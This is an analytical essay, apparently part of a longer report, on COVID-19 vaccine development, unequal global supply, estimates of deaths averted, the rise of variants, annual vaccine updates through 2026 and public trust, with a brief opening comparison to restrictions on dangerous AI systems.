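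Restrictions have coordination problems too, so the comparison favors them less than the critics suggest. In 2020, governments imposed export bans within weeks because each could act alone and for its own benefit. Nonproliferation depends on restraint, which governments handled worst that year, and a single published model can undo it. A resilience plan usually fails more gradually, since a hospital with good masks still protects its staff when a neighboring hospital has none. The critics' argument is strongest while only a few companies can build the most dangerous systems and one or two governments have authority over all of them.

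## Vaccines: fast development and slow, unequal supply

Border closures and lockdowns saved the most lives where they held the virus off until people could get a vaccine. In early 2020 nobody knew how long that would take. The fastest vaccine until then, against mumps in the 1960s, had taken about four years, and Hallett's *Module 4 Chair's Statement* puts the usual time at 10 to 20 years. Britain authorised a COVID-19 vaccine that had passed a large trial 326 days after scientists published the virus's genome. This was the greatest success in adapting to the pandemic. The vaccines are also a hard test of the scaling premise, because most of the excess deaths of the first two years came after the vaccines existed.

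### From genome to authorisation

| Event | Date | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists publish the genome | 11 January 2020 | n/a |
| Moderna and American government scientists settle their vaccine's design | 13 January 2020 | 2 |
| First volunteer receives Moderna's vaccine | 16 March 2020 | 63 |
| Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech start their large trials | 27 July 2020 | 133 |
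| Pfizer announces the first efficacy result | 9 November 2020 | 105 |
| Britain authorises the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine | 2 December 2020 | 23 |

Both vaccines use messenger RNA (mRNA), the molecule that carries instructions for making proteins inside a cell. Their mRNA carries instructions for the spike, the protein the virus uses to attach to human cells. Tiny droplets of fat carry the mRNA into the recipient's cells, which make the spike for a short time, and the immune system learns to recognise it. A company that already knows how to make one mRNA vaccine needs only the virus's genome to design another, because it can do so by changing the mRNA sequence.

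Design took two days. Testing took most of the rest, with 238 of the 326 days passing between the first injection and the first efficacy result. In a large trial, some volunteers get the vaccine, others get a placebo or an unrelated vaccine, and researchers wait for people to fall ill. Then

efficacy = 1 − (risk of illness with the vaccine ÷ risk of illness without it)

| Vaccine | People in the trial or analysis | Cases with the vaccine | Cases without it | Efficacy |
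|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pfizer–BioNTech | 43,448 | 8 | 162 | 95% |
| Moderna | 30,420 | 11 | 185 | 94% |
| Oxford–AstraZeneca (first analysis) | 11,636 | 30 | 101 | 70% |

The AstraZeneca figure combines groups that received different doses, and efficacy was 62% in the group that received the standard dose. All three results are for symptomatic illness over the first few months, so they did not show how long protection would last or how well the vaccines would stop people from infecting others.

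### What made the speed possible

The design took only two days because scientists had already solved the hard problems. The spike changes shape when the virus enters a cell, and antibodies that fit only the later shape are of little use. In 2017, researchers working on MERS reported that two small changes hold the spike in its first shape, and both Moderna and Pfizer–BioNTech used this finding. In 2005, Katalin Karikó and Drew Weissman had shown how to alter mRNA chemically so that the body does not react to it as a sign of infection. In 2018, American regulators had approved a drug that used fat droplets similar to those that carry the mRNA in these vaccines. The Oxford team, which used a harmless carrier virus instead of mRNA, had already tried a MERS vaccine of the same kind in people.

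The German company CureVac developed an mRNA vaccine that encoded the same stabilised spike but did not use Karikó and Weissman's chemical change. Its efficacy was only 48%. The missing change may explain only part of its lower efficacy, because CureVac also used a low dose and ran its trial against newer variants.

Developers usually finish one phase of testing before they pay for the next. They check safety in dozens of people, then choose a dose in hundreds, then measure efficacy in thousands, and they build a factory only after that. In 2020 they overlapped the phases and began manufacturing before they had results. British regulators reviewed data as it arrived instead of waiting for a complete application. Volunteers were also plentiful. Chris Whitty told the UK inquiry that more than a million people in Britain had joined trials and other studies, according to IBTimes UK's *Why the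 UK is Now Less Equipped for a Pandemic Than Before*.

The pandemic sped up the vaccine trials, because a trial ends when enough participants have fallen ill. In Pfizer's trial, nearly 1% of the comparison group fell ill within a few months. If the virus had been a tenth as common, the trial would have needed several times as many participants or much more time.

Governments took most of the risk of starting production early. Operation Warp Speed, the American programme launched in May 2020, had a budget of about $18 billion by the end of the year. It paid for Moderna's trials, ordered 100 million Moderna doses in advance, and funded several other developers. Pfizer refused development money but accepted a $1.95 billion order, payable on delivery. The German government awarded BioNTech up to €375 million. Lalani, Nagar and colleagues (2023), in *US public investment in development of mRNA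 covid-19 vaccines*, put American public spending on mRNA vaccines at $31.9 billion by March 2022. Only $337 million of that, about 1%, came before the pandemic.

Britain's Vaccine Taskforce followed the same logic on a smaller scale. Boris Johnson told one of its members that he hoped the first successful vaccine would "have a British flag on it". In a statement to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, the member recalls replying that the task was to find a good vaccine from anywhere, that the chances were small, and that Britain would have to invest before knowing which candidates worked. The taskforce ordered seven vaccines of four different types. Nearly all of them targeted the virus's spike protein, so a flaw in that approach would have made most of them fail together. By the end of October 2021 the vaccination programme had cost £5.6 billion, less than a quarter of the eventual bill for NHS Test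 and Trace.

### Why supply fell behind

High-income countries had given half their people at least one dose by about the start of July 2021, seven months after Britain authorised a vaccine. The world reached that level in November. Low-income countries never reached it, and Our World in Data put their share at about 30% when WHO ended the emergency in May 2023.

At first there were too few doses. Before the pandemic, factories made about 5 billion doses of all vaccines a year. In 2021 they made about 11 billion doses of COVID-19 vaccine, but a large part came late in the year. Few companies had ever produced the special fats for mRNA vaccines in bulk, and every manufacturer needed the same sterile bags, filters and glass vials. The American government used emergency powers to give its own suppliers priority for materials. In April 2021 the head of the Serum Institute of India, the world's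 largest vaccine maker by volume, publicly asked President Joe Biden to allow exports of raw materials. Accidents also reduced supply. Workers at a Baltimore plant that made two companies' vaccines contaminated up to 15 million doses of one with an ingredient of the other.

Governments also kept finished doses at home. The European Union began requiring export permits in January 2021, and in March Italy blocked a shipment of 250,000 AstraZeneca doses to Australia. India suspended most exports that spring as a severe wave of infections grew at home. Governments had restricted mask exports in the same way in 2020.

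COVAX suffered most. Its founders, among them WHO and the vaccine alliance Gavi, wanted rich and poor countries to buy together and share doses by population, starting with enough for 20% of each country's people. But rich governments made their own deals first, while COVAX had little cash. *Reserving coronavirus disease 2019 vaccines for global access* (So and Woo, 2020) found that countries with 14% of the world's population had reserved 51% of the doses ordered by mid-November 2020. COVAX also relied heavily on the Serum Institute, so India's export suspension removed its main source of doses. It delivered its first doses, to Ghana, 11 weeks after Britain vaccinated its first patient. By the end of 2021, it had delivered less than half of its target of 2 billion doses.

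India and South Africa proposed in October 2020 that the World Trade Organization suspend patents on vaccines. Members agreed to a much narrower version in June 2022, too late to affect the worst shortages. Patents were probably not the main constraint on supply in the first year. Moderna had promised in October 2020 not to enforce its patents during the pandemic, and nobody brought a copy of its vaccine to market. A South African company, Afrigen, reproduced the vaccine in the laboratory in early 2022 without Moderna's help. Sharing the know-how earlier could have saved some of that time, but companies had little reason to train their competitors.

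From early 2022, COVAX had more doses than many countries could use. The Pfizer vaccine needed storage at about −70°C, and clinics lacked staff. Donated doses often arrived close to their expiry date, and Nigeria had destroyed more than a million expired doses in December 2021. Many people had also already caught the virus or did not want the vaccine, so by then more factories would have helped little.

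Rich countries had similar but milder problems. Storage and delivery requirements kept British pharmacies "underutilised" in the early months, according to The Pharmaceutical Journal's *Use pharmacies earlier in future pandemics, says COVID-19 inquiry*. Even so, Hallett reports that between 82% and about 90% of adults in each of the UK's four nations had received a dose by July 2021. Uptake was lower in poorer areas and in some ethnic minority communities.

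### How many deaths the vaccines averted

Two prominent global estimates of the lives saved by COVID-19 vaccination are very far apart. They come from *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson, Barnsley and colleagues, 2022) and *Global Estimates of Lives and Life-Years Saved by COVID-19 Vaccination During 2020-2024* (Ioannidis, Pezzullo and colleagues, 2025).

| Estimate | Period | Deaths averted (millions) | Range |
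|---|---|---|---|
| Watson and colleagues, fitted to reported deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 14.4 | 13.7–15.9 |
| Watson and colleagues, fitted to excess deaths | December 2020 to December 2021 | 19.8 | 19.1–20.4 |
| Ioannidis and colleagues | 2020 to 2024 | 2.5 | 1.4–4.0 |

The gap is even wider when the estimates cover similar periods. Ioannidis and colleagues place 57% of the averted deaths in the Omicron period, which leaves about 1.1 million for roughly the year in which Watson and colleagues estimate 14 to 20 million.

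Watson and colleagues simulated the epidemic in 185 countries and territories, adjusted the simulations to match actual deaths, and then ran them again without vaccines, leaving everything else unchanged. That last assumption is the weak point, because if millions more people had been dying, others would have become more careful, as they did in 2020, and governments would have brought back restrictions. The model therefore probably overstates how many people would have died without vaccines, though another year of restrictions would also have done harm.

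Ioannidis and colleagues instead estimated how many vaccinated people caught the virus, how many of them would have died at each age without the vaccine, and what share of those deaths it prevented. They used lower fatality rates and assumed vaccines did little to slow the spread. They also assumed that vaccination cut the risk of death by 75% before Omicron and 50% afterwards, less than most studies found in the months after a dose.

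Small changes in that last assumption have large effects. If a share c of a group is vaccinated and the vaccine prevents a share v of deaths, then

deaths averted = observed deaths × cv / (1 − cv)

Suppose that 95% of a country's older people are vaccinated and 1,000 older people, vaccinated or not, still die of COVID-19. If the vaccine reduces the risk of death by 90%, it has prevented about 5,900 deaths. If it reduces the risk by 75%, it has prevented about 2,500.

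Evidence from individual places suggests that the lower estimate is too low. According to one study that Hallett cites, vaccines had saved almost 450,000 people aged 25 or over in England by March 2023. That would be 18% of Ioannidis and colleagues' global total, though England has less than 1% of the world's population. England's old population and high vaccination rate hardly account for so large a share, but the English figure depends on assumed protection too. The evidence from Hong Kong depends less on modelling. Many of its oldest residents were still unvaccinated when Omicron arrived in early 2022, and about 9,000 people died within a few months in a city of 7.4 million. About 70% of them had not had a single dose. Vaccines probably saved well over 2.5 million but fewer than 19.8 million lives worldwide.

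Watson and colleagues also estimate how many deaths unequal supply caused. If every country had met WHO's target of vaccinating 40% of its people by the end of 2021, about 600,000 more people would have lived. That is small compared with their total for lives saved by vaccines, because poor countries have young populations. Giving the same doses to older people first would have saved more lives.

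### Proposals that might have saved time

In a human challenge trial, researchers deliberately expose vaccinated volunteers to the virus instead of waiting for them to catch it. Supporters argued in spring 2020 that this could replace or shorten the large trials, which took 105 days to give a first result. Young, healthy volunteers faced a low risk, and many people were willing to take it. But researchers first have to manufacture the virus to a medical standard and find a suitable dose. Britain funded such a study in October 2020, and researchers exposed the first volunteer the following March. Of the 34 people in the main analysis, 18 became infected, and none became seriously ill.

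If preparation for a challenge trial had begun in February 2020, the trial might have shown by late summer whether a vaccine worked. It would have provided little evidence about older people or rare side effects, so regulators would still have wanted larger trials. Because few doses existed in autumn 2020, authorising a vaccine two months earlier would not have brought the whole vaccination programme forward by two months. Challenge trials would be more useful against a disease that is dangerous but still rare, because an ordinary trial would take too long to collect cases.

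Delaying second doses was a better idea for 2021. On 30 December 2020, Britain extended the gap between doses from three or four weeks to as many as twelve, so that more people could have a first dose. If one dose gives 80% protection against severe illness and two give 95%, a million doses protect the equivalent of 800,000 people if each person gets one dose, and 475,000 if each gets two. The policy helps whenever one dose gives more than half the protection of two.

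American regulators refused to follow Britain in lengthening the gap between doses because the trials had not tested it. Their caution was reasonable at the time, but British data soon showed that a single dose prevented about 80% of hospital admissions among people over 70, and that the longer gap produced a stronger immune response. Because a single dose was less effective against the Delta variant, Britain later shortened the gap to eight weeks for the people most at risk. This is a good example of a government changing its policy, at almost no cost, as evidence came in.

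The fast COVID-19 vaccine trials could not reliably detect very rare side effects. The AstraZeneca vaccine caused sometimes fatal blood clots in roughly 1 in 100,000 recipients, more often in younger adults. In a trial that gave the vaccine to 20,000 people, the expected number of cases would be 0.2, so there would most likely be none. Finding the problem required monitoring during the rollout, which detected the clots within a few months.

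### How much depended on a head start

The pre-pandemic research cost little compared with the doses, but more money in 2020 could not have replaced it, because scientists needed years to learn how to stabilise a coronavirus spike. They also had some luck with the target. Most people recover from COVID-19, so the immune system can evidently defeat the virus. HIV mutates faster and hides in the body, and four decades of well-funded work have not produced a vaccine against it. The difficulty of making a vaccine against an unfamiliar pathogen could fall anywhere between these two cases.

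Even for coronaviruses, the head start was partly accidental. Interest in SARS vaccines faded after the disease disappeared. Researchers in Texas had one ready for human trials by 2016 but could not find the money to run them. The work that proved most useful survived largely because MERS emerged and companies hoped to use mRNA against cancer.

Treatment with dexamethasone, a cheap steroid tested in Britain's RECOVERY trial, depended far less on foresight. The drug calms the patient's immune reaction and does not act on the virus, so nobody had to design it for COVID-19. Hallett gives an estimate that by March 2021 it had saved 22,000 lives in Britain and a million worldwide. A system that can test existing drugs quickly is therefore a good second defence against a threat nobody has studied. But Britain put less effort into drugs than into vaccines. In the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *31 January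 2025* (2025) transcript, a lawyer making a closing statement describes the drugs programme as slower and more bureaucratic, and says it failed people with weak immune systems, whom vaccines protected least.

### The Module 4 report and Britain's response

Hallett published her report on vaccines and treatments on 16 April 2026. She calls them "two of the success stories of the pandemic" and credits earlier research, the taskforce, funding at risk and flexible regulation. She also finds that safety monitoring worked. Her five recommendations are to:

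- set up an expert panel to oversee Britain's readiness to develop, buy and make vaccines and drugs;
- give regulators access to up-to-date patient data from the whole UK;
- plan vaccination campaigns with the communities where uptake was low;
- measure which efforts to raise uptake work;
- reform payments to people whom vaccines have harmed.

The last of these is about a scheme that pays £120,000 to people assessed as at least 60% disabled and nothing to anyone else. According to The Week's *What is the Covid vaccine compensation scheme?*, just over 1% of the more than 24,000 people who made COVID-19 claims had received a payment, and most of those had had the AstraZeneca vaccine. Hallett wants larger payments, graded by the severity of the injury. She argues that a state which asks people to accept a small risk partly for the sake of others should support the few who are injured.

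Britain did not have enough vaccine manufacturing capacity, according to a government slide from April 2020 that counsel read out in the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *20 January 2025* (2025) transcript. Officials wanted £70–93 million to speed up a new national centre. Clive Dix, a former chair of the taskforce, described how that centre was later abandoned and how an attempt to get the drug company GSK to make COVID-19 vaccines in Britain failed, according to Covid-19 Bereaved Families for Justice's *Closing Submissions For Module 4* (2025). Nichola Brook, a solicitor for bereaved families, told IBTimes UK that Britain is less equipped to make vaccines now than when the pandemic began. That is debatable because Moderna has since opened an mRNA factory in Oxfordshire, though a single company's factory is a narrow base for national supply.

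The Department of Health and Social Care's *UK government response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 4 report* (2026) was published on 16 October, six months after the Inquiry's report. It sets out what the government has done about each of the five recommendations and where it plans to do more. The Week reports that ministers intend to reform the payment scheme. In March the government had also promised better access to vaccines and drugs in its pandemic strategy, which Healthcare Management's *Government publishes £1bn Pandemic Strategy* values at £1 billion. Hallett warned that Britain must not let the capability it had in 2020 "wither", but the response does not guarantee that Britain will keep funding it between pandemics.

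### The 100 Days Mission and the American cancellations

In 2021 the G7, a group of rich democracies, adopted the 100 Days Mission, which aims to have tests, treatments and vaccines ready within 100 days of the declaration of an international emergency. For COVID-19, the deadline would have been 9 May 2020. The large vaccine trials alone took longer than 100 days to give their first result, so faster laboratory work is not enough to meet the target. Regulators would have to authorise a vaccine based on smaller trials and signs of immunity in the blood. They can trust this evidence only if researchers have already studied similar vaccines against related viruses. CEPI, an international fund for epidemic vaccines, is therefore paying for prototype vaccines against whole virus families.

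Progress is uneven. Uganda declared an outbreak of Sudan virus, a relative of the best-known Ebola virus, on 30 January 2025, and health workers began a vaccine trial four days later because doses already existed. Supply is still slower than development. Rich countries had used an mpox vaccine widely since 2022, but the first doses didn't reach the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where the disease was killing far more people, until September 2024. Many other dangerous viruses have no approved vaccine or drug.

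The United States has cut funding for mRNA technology, which made the fast vaccine development of 2020 possible. In August 2025 its health department, under Robert F. Kennedy Jr., announced that it would wind down 22 mRNA vaccine projects worth nearly $500 million. It had already cancelled awards to Moderna for vaccines against pandemic influenza. Kennedy said that mRNA vaccines do not protect effectively against upper-airway infections, that mutations defeat them, and that their risks exceed their benefits for respiratory viruses. The department planned to fund other types of vaccine, including those made from whole killed viruses.

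Kennedy's first point is partly right, because protection against infection faded within months. But protection against severe illness lasted much longer, and other injected vaccines also protect the nose and throat poorly. Mutation is a better argument for mRNA than against it, because manufacturers can change the sequence quickly, whereas growing a new virus in eggs or cells takes months. The claim about risks conflicts with most of the safety evidence and with even the lowest serious estimate of deaths averted. Michael Osterholm, an epidemiologist at the University of Minnesota, called Kennedy's decision the most dangerous public health decision he had seen in 50 years.

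Jay Bhattacharya, director of the National Institutes of Health, defended the cuts on different grounds, arguing that the public no longer trusted the technology. This argument is harder to dismiss, because a vaccine can't protect people who refuse it. It could justify funding alternatives alongside mRNA, but the department removed the fastest option before any alternative had proved as fast.

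## Variants: a virus that changed faster than the response

Scientists can rewrite the sequence of an mRNA vaccine in days, but regulators did not authorise a vaccine adapted to Omicron until August 2022, almost nine months after WHO classed Omicron as a variant of concern. By then two later versions of Omicron had spread around the world. How much that lag mattered depends on how well the older defences worked in the meantime.

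### Where new variants come from

Most of the virus's mutations either have no effect or harm it. A mutation tends to become common if it helps the virus infect more people, either by making it more contagious or by letting it escape immunity from vaccines and earlier infections.

*On the Evolutionary Trajectory of SARS-CoV-2* explains that an ordinary infection rarely passes on new mutations because it is short and only a few virus particles start the next infection. Yet Alpha, Delta and Omicron each appeared with many mutations at once, rather than through the gradual change one would expect. Omicron had more than 30 in its spike protein alone.

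The most likely source of these leaps is long infections in people whose immune systems cannot clear the virus. *Prevalence of persistent SARS-CoV-2 in a large community surveillance study* notes that such infections can last for months or years. This gives the virus time to collect mutations, and a partial immune response favours those that help the virus evade it. *Drivers of adaptive evolution during chronic SARS-CoV-2 infections* examined 27 long infections and found many of the mutations that define the major variants. But some mutations linked to worldwide spread were missing, which suggests a trade-off between escaping antibodies and spreading well. If so, most long infections do not produce a variant that could cause a new wave.

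*Accelerated SARS-CoV-2 intrahost evolution leading to distinct genotypes during chronic infection* gives two explanations for major variants other than long infections. The virus may have changed gradually among people whose infections nobody was sequencing, or it may have changed in animals. The evidence for long infections is strong but indirect, since nobody has traced a major variant to a particular patient.

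### How quickly a variant takes over

Let p be the new variant's share of infections, p0 its share at the start, and s the difference between its daily growth rate and that of the older variant. If both grow or shrink exponentially, the ratio of new-variant to old-variant infections after t days is

p/(1 − p) = p0/(1 − p0) × e^(st)

For a variant to go from 1% to 50% of cases, the ratio of its cases to all others has to rise from 1/99 to 1. If that ratio grows exponentially at a rate of s per day, this takes ln(99)/s days, or about 4.6/s. That is 46 days when s is 0.1 and 18 days when s is 0.25.

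The total number of cases does not appear in this formula, so a variant can take over while the epidemic is shrinking. Suppose a lockdown holds the old variant's Rt at 0.8, while a new variant's, which is 77% higher, is about 1.42. Each infection leads to the next after 5.5 days. If infections start at 10,000 a day, 1% of them with the new variant, the total falls to about 3,800 a day after four weeks, and a government watching only the total would think its lockdown was working. Four weeks later, the total has risen to about 4,500 a day, and more than three-quarters of those infections are with the new variant.

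Sequencing more samples reveals a new variant earlier, but it saves the least time with the variants that spread fastest. A laboratory network that sequences ten times as many samples can find a variant when its share of cases is about a tenth as large. Detection then comes ln(10)/s days earlier, where s is the variant's daily growth advantage. That is 23 days if s is 0.1 but only 9 if s is 0.25.

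### Alpha, Delta and Omicron

The table compares the three variants. The growth advantages of Delta over Alpha and of Omicron over Delta are calculated from estimates of their reproduction numbers, assuming 5.5 days between infections.

| | Alpha | Delta | Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earliest known sample | September 2020, England | October 2020, India | 8 November 2021, South Africa |
| Classed as a variant of concern | 18 December 2020 | 11 May 2021 | 26 November 2021 |
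| Reproduction number compared with the previous variant | 43–90% higher | About 40–60% higher | About 3.3 times as high |
| Growth advantage s, per day | 0.104 | 0.061–0.085 | 0.22 |
| Time from 1% to 50% at that rate | 44 days | 54–75 days | 21 days |
| Most infections in England from | Late December 2020 | Second half of May 2021 | Mid-December 2021 |

Alpha grew during England's second lockdown in November 2020, much as in the example above. In *Estimated transmissibility and impact of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 in England*, Davies, Abbott and colleagues (2021) estimated its advantage from more than 150,000 British virus sequences and tested five possible reasons for it. Greater transmissibility fitted the data best. Immune escape fitted badly, which makes sense because most people had no immunity to escape. Alpha's advantage was smaller in Denmark, at 55%, and *Biological Properties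 of SARS-CoV-2 Variants* says newer research puts it at 30–40%. In *Spatiotemporal invasion dynamics of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7 emergence*, Kraemer and colleagues used mobile phone data to show that Alpha's spread across Britain also depended on how much people travelled and when lockdowns began.

British laboratories had a sample of Alpha in September, but government advisers published their warning only on 18 December, according to *Introduction and transmission of SARS-CoV-2 lineage B.1.1.7, Alpha variant, in Denmark*. Two days later the government tightened restrictions in the worst-affected regions, and on 5 January it imposed a third national lockdown. Davies and colleagues projected that without a large vaccination campaign, more people would die in the first half of 2021 than in all of 2020, even under strict measures. Vaccinating 2 million people a week would do much to prevent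 a later resurgence, but only restrictions could act fast enough to lower the peak substantially.

Britain had more time to respond to Delta. When the variant arrived, many British adults had received only one vaccine dose, which gave about 31% protection against symptomatic illness from Delta, compared with 49% against Alpha. In June 2021 the government postponed the end of England's restrictions by four weeks. Unlike most of the delays in 2020, this one had a definite purpose, which was to let more people get their second dose.

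Scientists in southern Africa found Omicron quickly. A common PCR test looks for three stretches of the virus's genome, and Omicron, like Alpha, has a deletion that makes one of them undetectable. *Rapid epidemic expansion of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant in southern Africa* (Viana, Moyo and colleagues, 2022) describes how South African laboratories noticed more tests missing that stretch in November 2021 and sequenced those samples first. On 19 November they had eight genomes of an unknown variant. Laboratories in Botswana had found it independently and made their sequences public on 23 November. WHO classed it as a variant of concern three days later.

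Omicron left little time to respond. The common ancestor of the sampled viruses dates from about 9 October 2021. *Relative Reproduction Number of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron* (Nishiura, Ito and colleagues, 2021) puts the gap between emergence and recognition at two months. *The rapid replacement of the Delta variant by Omicron (B.1.1.529) in England* reports that Britain's first sequenced case was on 27 November, the day after WHO designated Omicron a variant of concern. By 16 December, laboratories in 87 countries had detected the variant.

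Omicron's advantage probably came mainly from immune escape. *Attenuated fusogenicity and pathogenicity of SARS-CoV-2 Omicron variant* estimates that its reproduction number in South Africa was 3.31 times Delta's. In Gauteng, the province around Johannesburg, more than 70% of people had antibodies. If those people had all been immune to Delta but not to Omicron, Omicron could have infected 1/(1 − 0.7), or about 3.3, times as many people without being more contagious. Real immunity is partial, so the close match is partly coincidence, but *The Spread of SARS-CoV-2 Variant Omicron* also finds that immune escape can explain cases doubling every 2.0 to 3.3 days.

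Omicron was also hard to predict. Delta was dominant, so some scientists expected the next major variant to descend from it, but Omicron came from a different branch of the family tree.

### What happened to vaccine protection

England's public health agencies measured how well the Pfizer–BioNTech vaccine protected people against each variant. (The hospital figures for Omicron combine several vaccines.)

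| Protection against | Alpha | Delta | Omicron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Symptomatic illness, soon after two doses | 94% | 88% | 66% |
| Symptomatic illness, about six months after two doses | n/a | 63% | 9% |
| Hospital admission, two doses | 95% | 96% | 44% after about six months |
| Hospital admission, soon after a booster | n/a | n/a | About 90% |

Six months after the second vaccine dose, protection against symptomatic Omicron had almost vanished, but protection against hospital admission had fallen much less, to 44%. One reason is that antibodies have to recognise the spike well to prevent infection. T cells, which destroy infected cells and help limit illness, recognise many fragments of the virus, and most of these had not changed in Omicron. The 44% probably understates protection against severe COVID-19, because Omicron was so widespread that counts of COVID-19 admissions included infected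 patients admitted for other reasons.

Omicron was also inherently less harmful, which was luck. Alpha and Delta had both been more dangerous than their predecessors, and evolution does not guarantee that a new variant will be milder. Omicron still killed thousands of unvaccinated old people in Hong Kong.

### How long each response took

The fastest effective response to Omicron used a vaccine designed for the original virus. On 29 November 2021, three days after WHO named Omicron a variant of concern, Britain cut the wait for a booster from six months to three. Shortly before Christmas, health services gave more than 900,000 boosters on some days. A Pfizer booster raised protection against symptomatic Omicron to about 67%. Protection fell below 50% after about ten weeks, but by then the first wave had passed its peak.

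Adapted boosters took much longer:

- Britain authorised the first one on 15 August 2022, 262 days after WHO's decision. It combined the original spike with that of BA.1, the first version of Omicron, which BA.2 and then BA.5 had already displaced.
- The United States authorised boosters with the spike shared by BA.4 and BA.5 on 31 August. They matched the dominant variant, but no human trial of that exact version had reported results. Regulators relied on trials of the BA.1 version and on tests in mice.

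Under the second approach, the American regulator authorised the boosters only two months after asking companies to target BA.4 and BA.5. Companies could produce a new version in about two months, and most of the remaining delay came from trials and deciding which version to make. Skipping a full trial for each update is reasonable when the change is small and the basic vaccine has a long safety record, and it was probably the most useful procedural change of the period. In early comparisons, though, the adapted boosters raised antibodies against BA.5 only modestly more than another dose of the old vaccine did.

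Antibody drugs fared much worse. Most contain one or two laboratory-made antibodies, each of which attaches to a small site on the spike, so a few mutations can make them useless. Viana and colleagues pointed out that Omicron had changed the sites targeted by two authorised combinations. American regulators in effect ended the use of both on 24 January 2022, about a month after Omicron had become the most common variant in the United States. That April they withdrew sotrovimab, which had worked against BA.1. A replacement, bebtelovimab, was authorised only from February to November. In January 2023 they withdrew Evusheld, which was given to people with weak immune systems to prevent COVID-19, and the country had no authorised antibody drug against the virus until March 2024. Vaccines protected these patients least, so they lost the most, and their long infections may produce new variants.

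### Vaccine updates to late 2026

The virus has changed more slowly since Omicron's first year. *Using big sequencing data to identify chronic SARS-Coronavirus-2 infections* describes a series of variants, from Alpha to BA.5, that each took over globally, followed by milder shifts in which several related variants circulated together. Regulators now have the vaccines updated annually, as they do for influenza. The table shows the American mRNA vaccines.

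| Approved or authorised | Target | Most common American variant at about that time | Most common by the following midwinter |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | BA.4/BA.5 and the original virus | BA.5 | XBB.1.5 |
| September 2023 | XBB.1.5 | EG.5 | JN.1 |
| August 2024 | KP.2 | KP.3.1.1 | XEC |
| August 2025 | LP.8.1 | XFG | XFG |
| August 2026 | XFG | XFG.1.1 | PJ.2.1 (early December) |

In all five years, a variant other than the target was the most common by midwinter. The 2026 vaccine was a close match when KSL's *FDA approves updated COVID-19 vaccines* reported its approval for people aged 65 and over and younger people at higher risk. But WHO dates the earliest sample of XFG to 27 January 2025, 19 months before the approval, and the next variant, PJ.2.1, was already growing. IBTimes UK's *New COVID Variant* cites WHO figures that put it at 1% of sequences worldwide in mid-August and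 11.6% eight weeks later. That is an s of about 0.046, less than half of Alpha's, and at that rate a variant takes 100 days to go from 1% to 50%. By early December, PJ.2.1 was the leading variant in the United States, according to Scripps News' *A new Covid-19 variant is driving up cases in the US*, and made up more than 45% of Canadian cases, according to CityNews' *COVID-19 activity rising with new variant spreading in Canada, U.S* (2026).

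PJ.2.1 arose in a single leap, as Omicron did, with 24 changes in its spike protein compared with its closest relative. Yet antibodies from people who received the 2025 or 2026 vaccine still neutralised it in the laboratory. Among 22 people who received the XFG vaccine, antibody levels against PJ.2.1 rose 2.8-fold within about two weeks. WHO's *Risk Evaluation for SARS-CoV-2 Variant Under Monitoring* rates the added risk to public health as low, though with low confidence.

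A very different variant, BA.3.2, provides a clearer test of whether immunity has become broad. South African scientists collected the first known sample in November 2024, and the variant had reached 23 countries by February 2026, according to CDC's *Early Detection and Surveillance of the SARS-CoV-2 Variant BA.3.2*. In blood tests described in WHO's *Statement on the antigen composition of COVID-19 vaccines* (2026), animals exposed only to a recent variant of the JN.1 family, which includes XFG and LP.8.1, had few antibodies that worked against BA.3.2, but people with typical histories of infection and vaccination had antibodies that worked against both BA.3.2 and the JN.1 family. In several countries, BA.3.2 also made up a larger share of infections in young children, who have been exposed to fewer variants, than in adults, though the numbers are small.

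Broad immunity makes the choice of vaccine target less critical. In May 2026 WHO's advisers recommended keeping LP.8.1 as the target, while EMA, the European Union's medicines regulator, preferred XFG. Recent members of the JN.1 family typically differ only about twofold in how well antibodies neutralise them, so either choice was defensible. Getting a dose at all probably matters more, and Scripps News reports that only about 14% of American adults had received the new vaccine by early December.

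Surveillance has declined too. Laboratories produced more than 100,000 Omicron genomes within about five weeks of its discovery. *COVID-19 Genomic Sequencing analysis* (Honey, 2026) counts 19,109 genomes of all variants worldwide for the nearly four months to 25 October 2026, although late reports will add to this. WHO took 18 days from the first known sample to classify Omicron and 178 days to put PJ.2.1 on its lowest watch list. PJ.2.1 spread more slowly and seemed less dangerous, so the two delays are not fully comparable, but a variant that spread as fast as Omicron would now probably go unrecognised for longer.

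### Specific and general defences

How well a defence survived new variants depended largely on what it acted on.

| Defence | What it acts on | Effect of new variants |
|---|---|---|
| Antibody drugs | One or two small sites on the spike | Most stopped working |
| Original vaccines | The whole spike, through several parts of the immune system | Large loss against infection, smaller loss against severe illness |
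| Paxlovid, an antiviral drug | An enzyme the virus needs to copy itself | Still effective |
| Dexamethasone | The patient's immune reaction | None expected |
| Clean indoor air | Airborne particles of any kind | Still removes them, but more contagious variants need more of it |

The PCR test that helped reveal Omicron was also a general tool. It looked for three stretches of the genome, so it still detected infections when one target failed, and scientists could treat that failure as a sign of a possible new variant.

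Ventilation and filters remove airborne virus whatever its mutations. In a room where air mixes well, the amount of airborne virus is roughly inversely proportional to the number of times an hour that they replace or clean all the air. Raising that number from two to six cuts the amount by two-thirds, but a new variant that needs only a third of the dose to infect someone would cancel the gain. Better ventilation also does less for people talking face to face, and refitting a country's schools and offices takes years. General defences like these do not become obsolete as antibody drugs did, but they can become insufficient, and governments have to build most of them before the emergency.

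Immunity became widespread, but people acquired much of it by catching the virus, and millions died in the process. Infection was far less deadly when people were vaccinated first, as Australia and New Zealand show. Still, a defender of the resilience-first strategy cannot count broad immunity as purely a success of adaptation, since part of it came from the harm that adaptation was supposed to limit.

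The premise that societies can keep pace with a threat is false if it means redesigning defences as fast as the threat changes. Omicron became dominant in England about three weeks after its first sequenced case there, while the redesigned vaccine took nearly nine months. The premise holds better if it means limiting the worst harm with defences that don't have to match every version. Those defences had a great advantage against COVID-19 because the virus's mutations arose by chance, and selection favoured whatever spread best at the time, even if it was milder. An attacker who adapts deliberately could look for the defence that everyone relies on and target it.

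## Public trust and willingness to cooperate

Tests, isolation and vaccines work only if people accept them, which depends partly on trust. Surveys measure at least three kinds: trust in government leaders and officials, trust in the scientists, doctors and health agencies who give advice, and interpersonal trust, which is the belief that most other people behave decently. A country can have a lot of one kind and little of another. Interpersonal trust matters because someone who expects the neighbours to ignore a lockdown has less reason to obey it.

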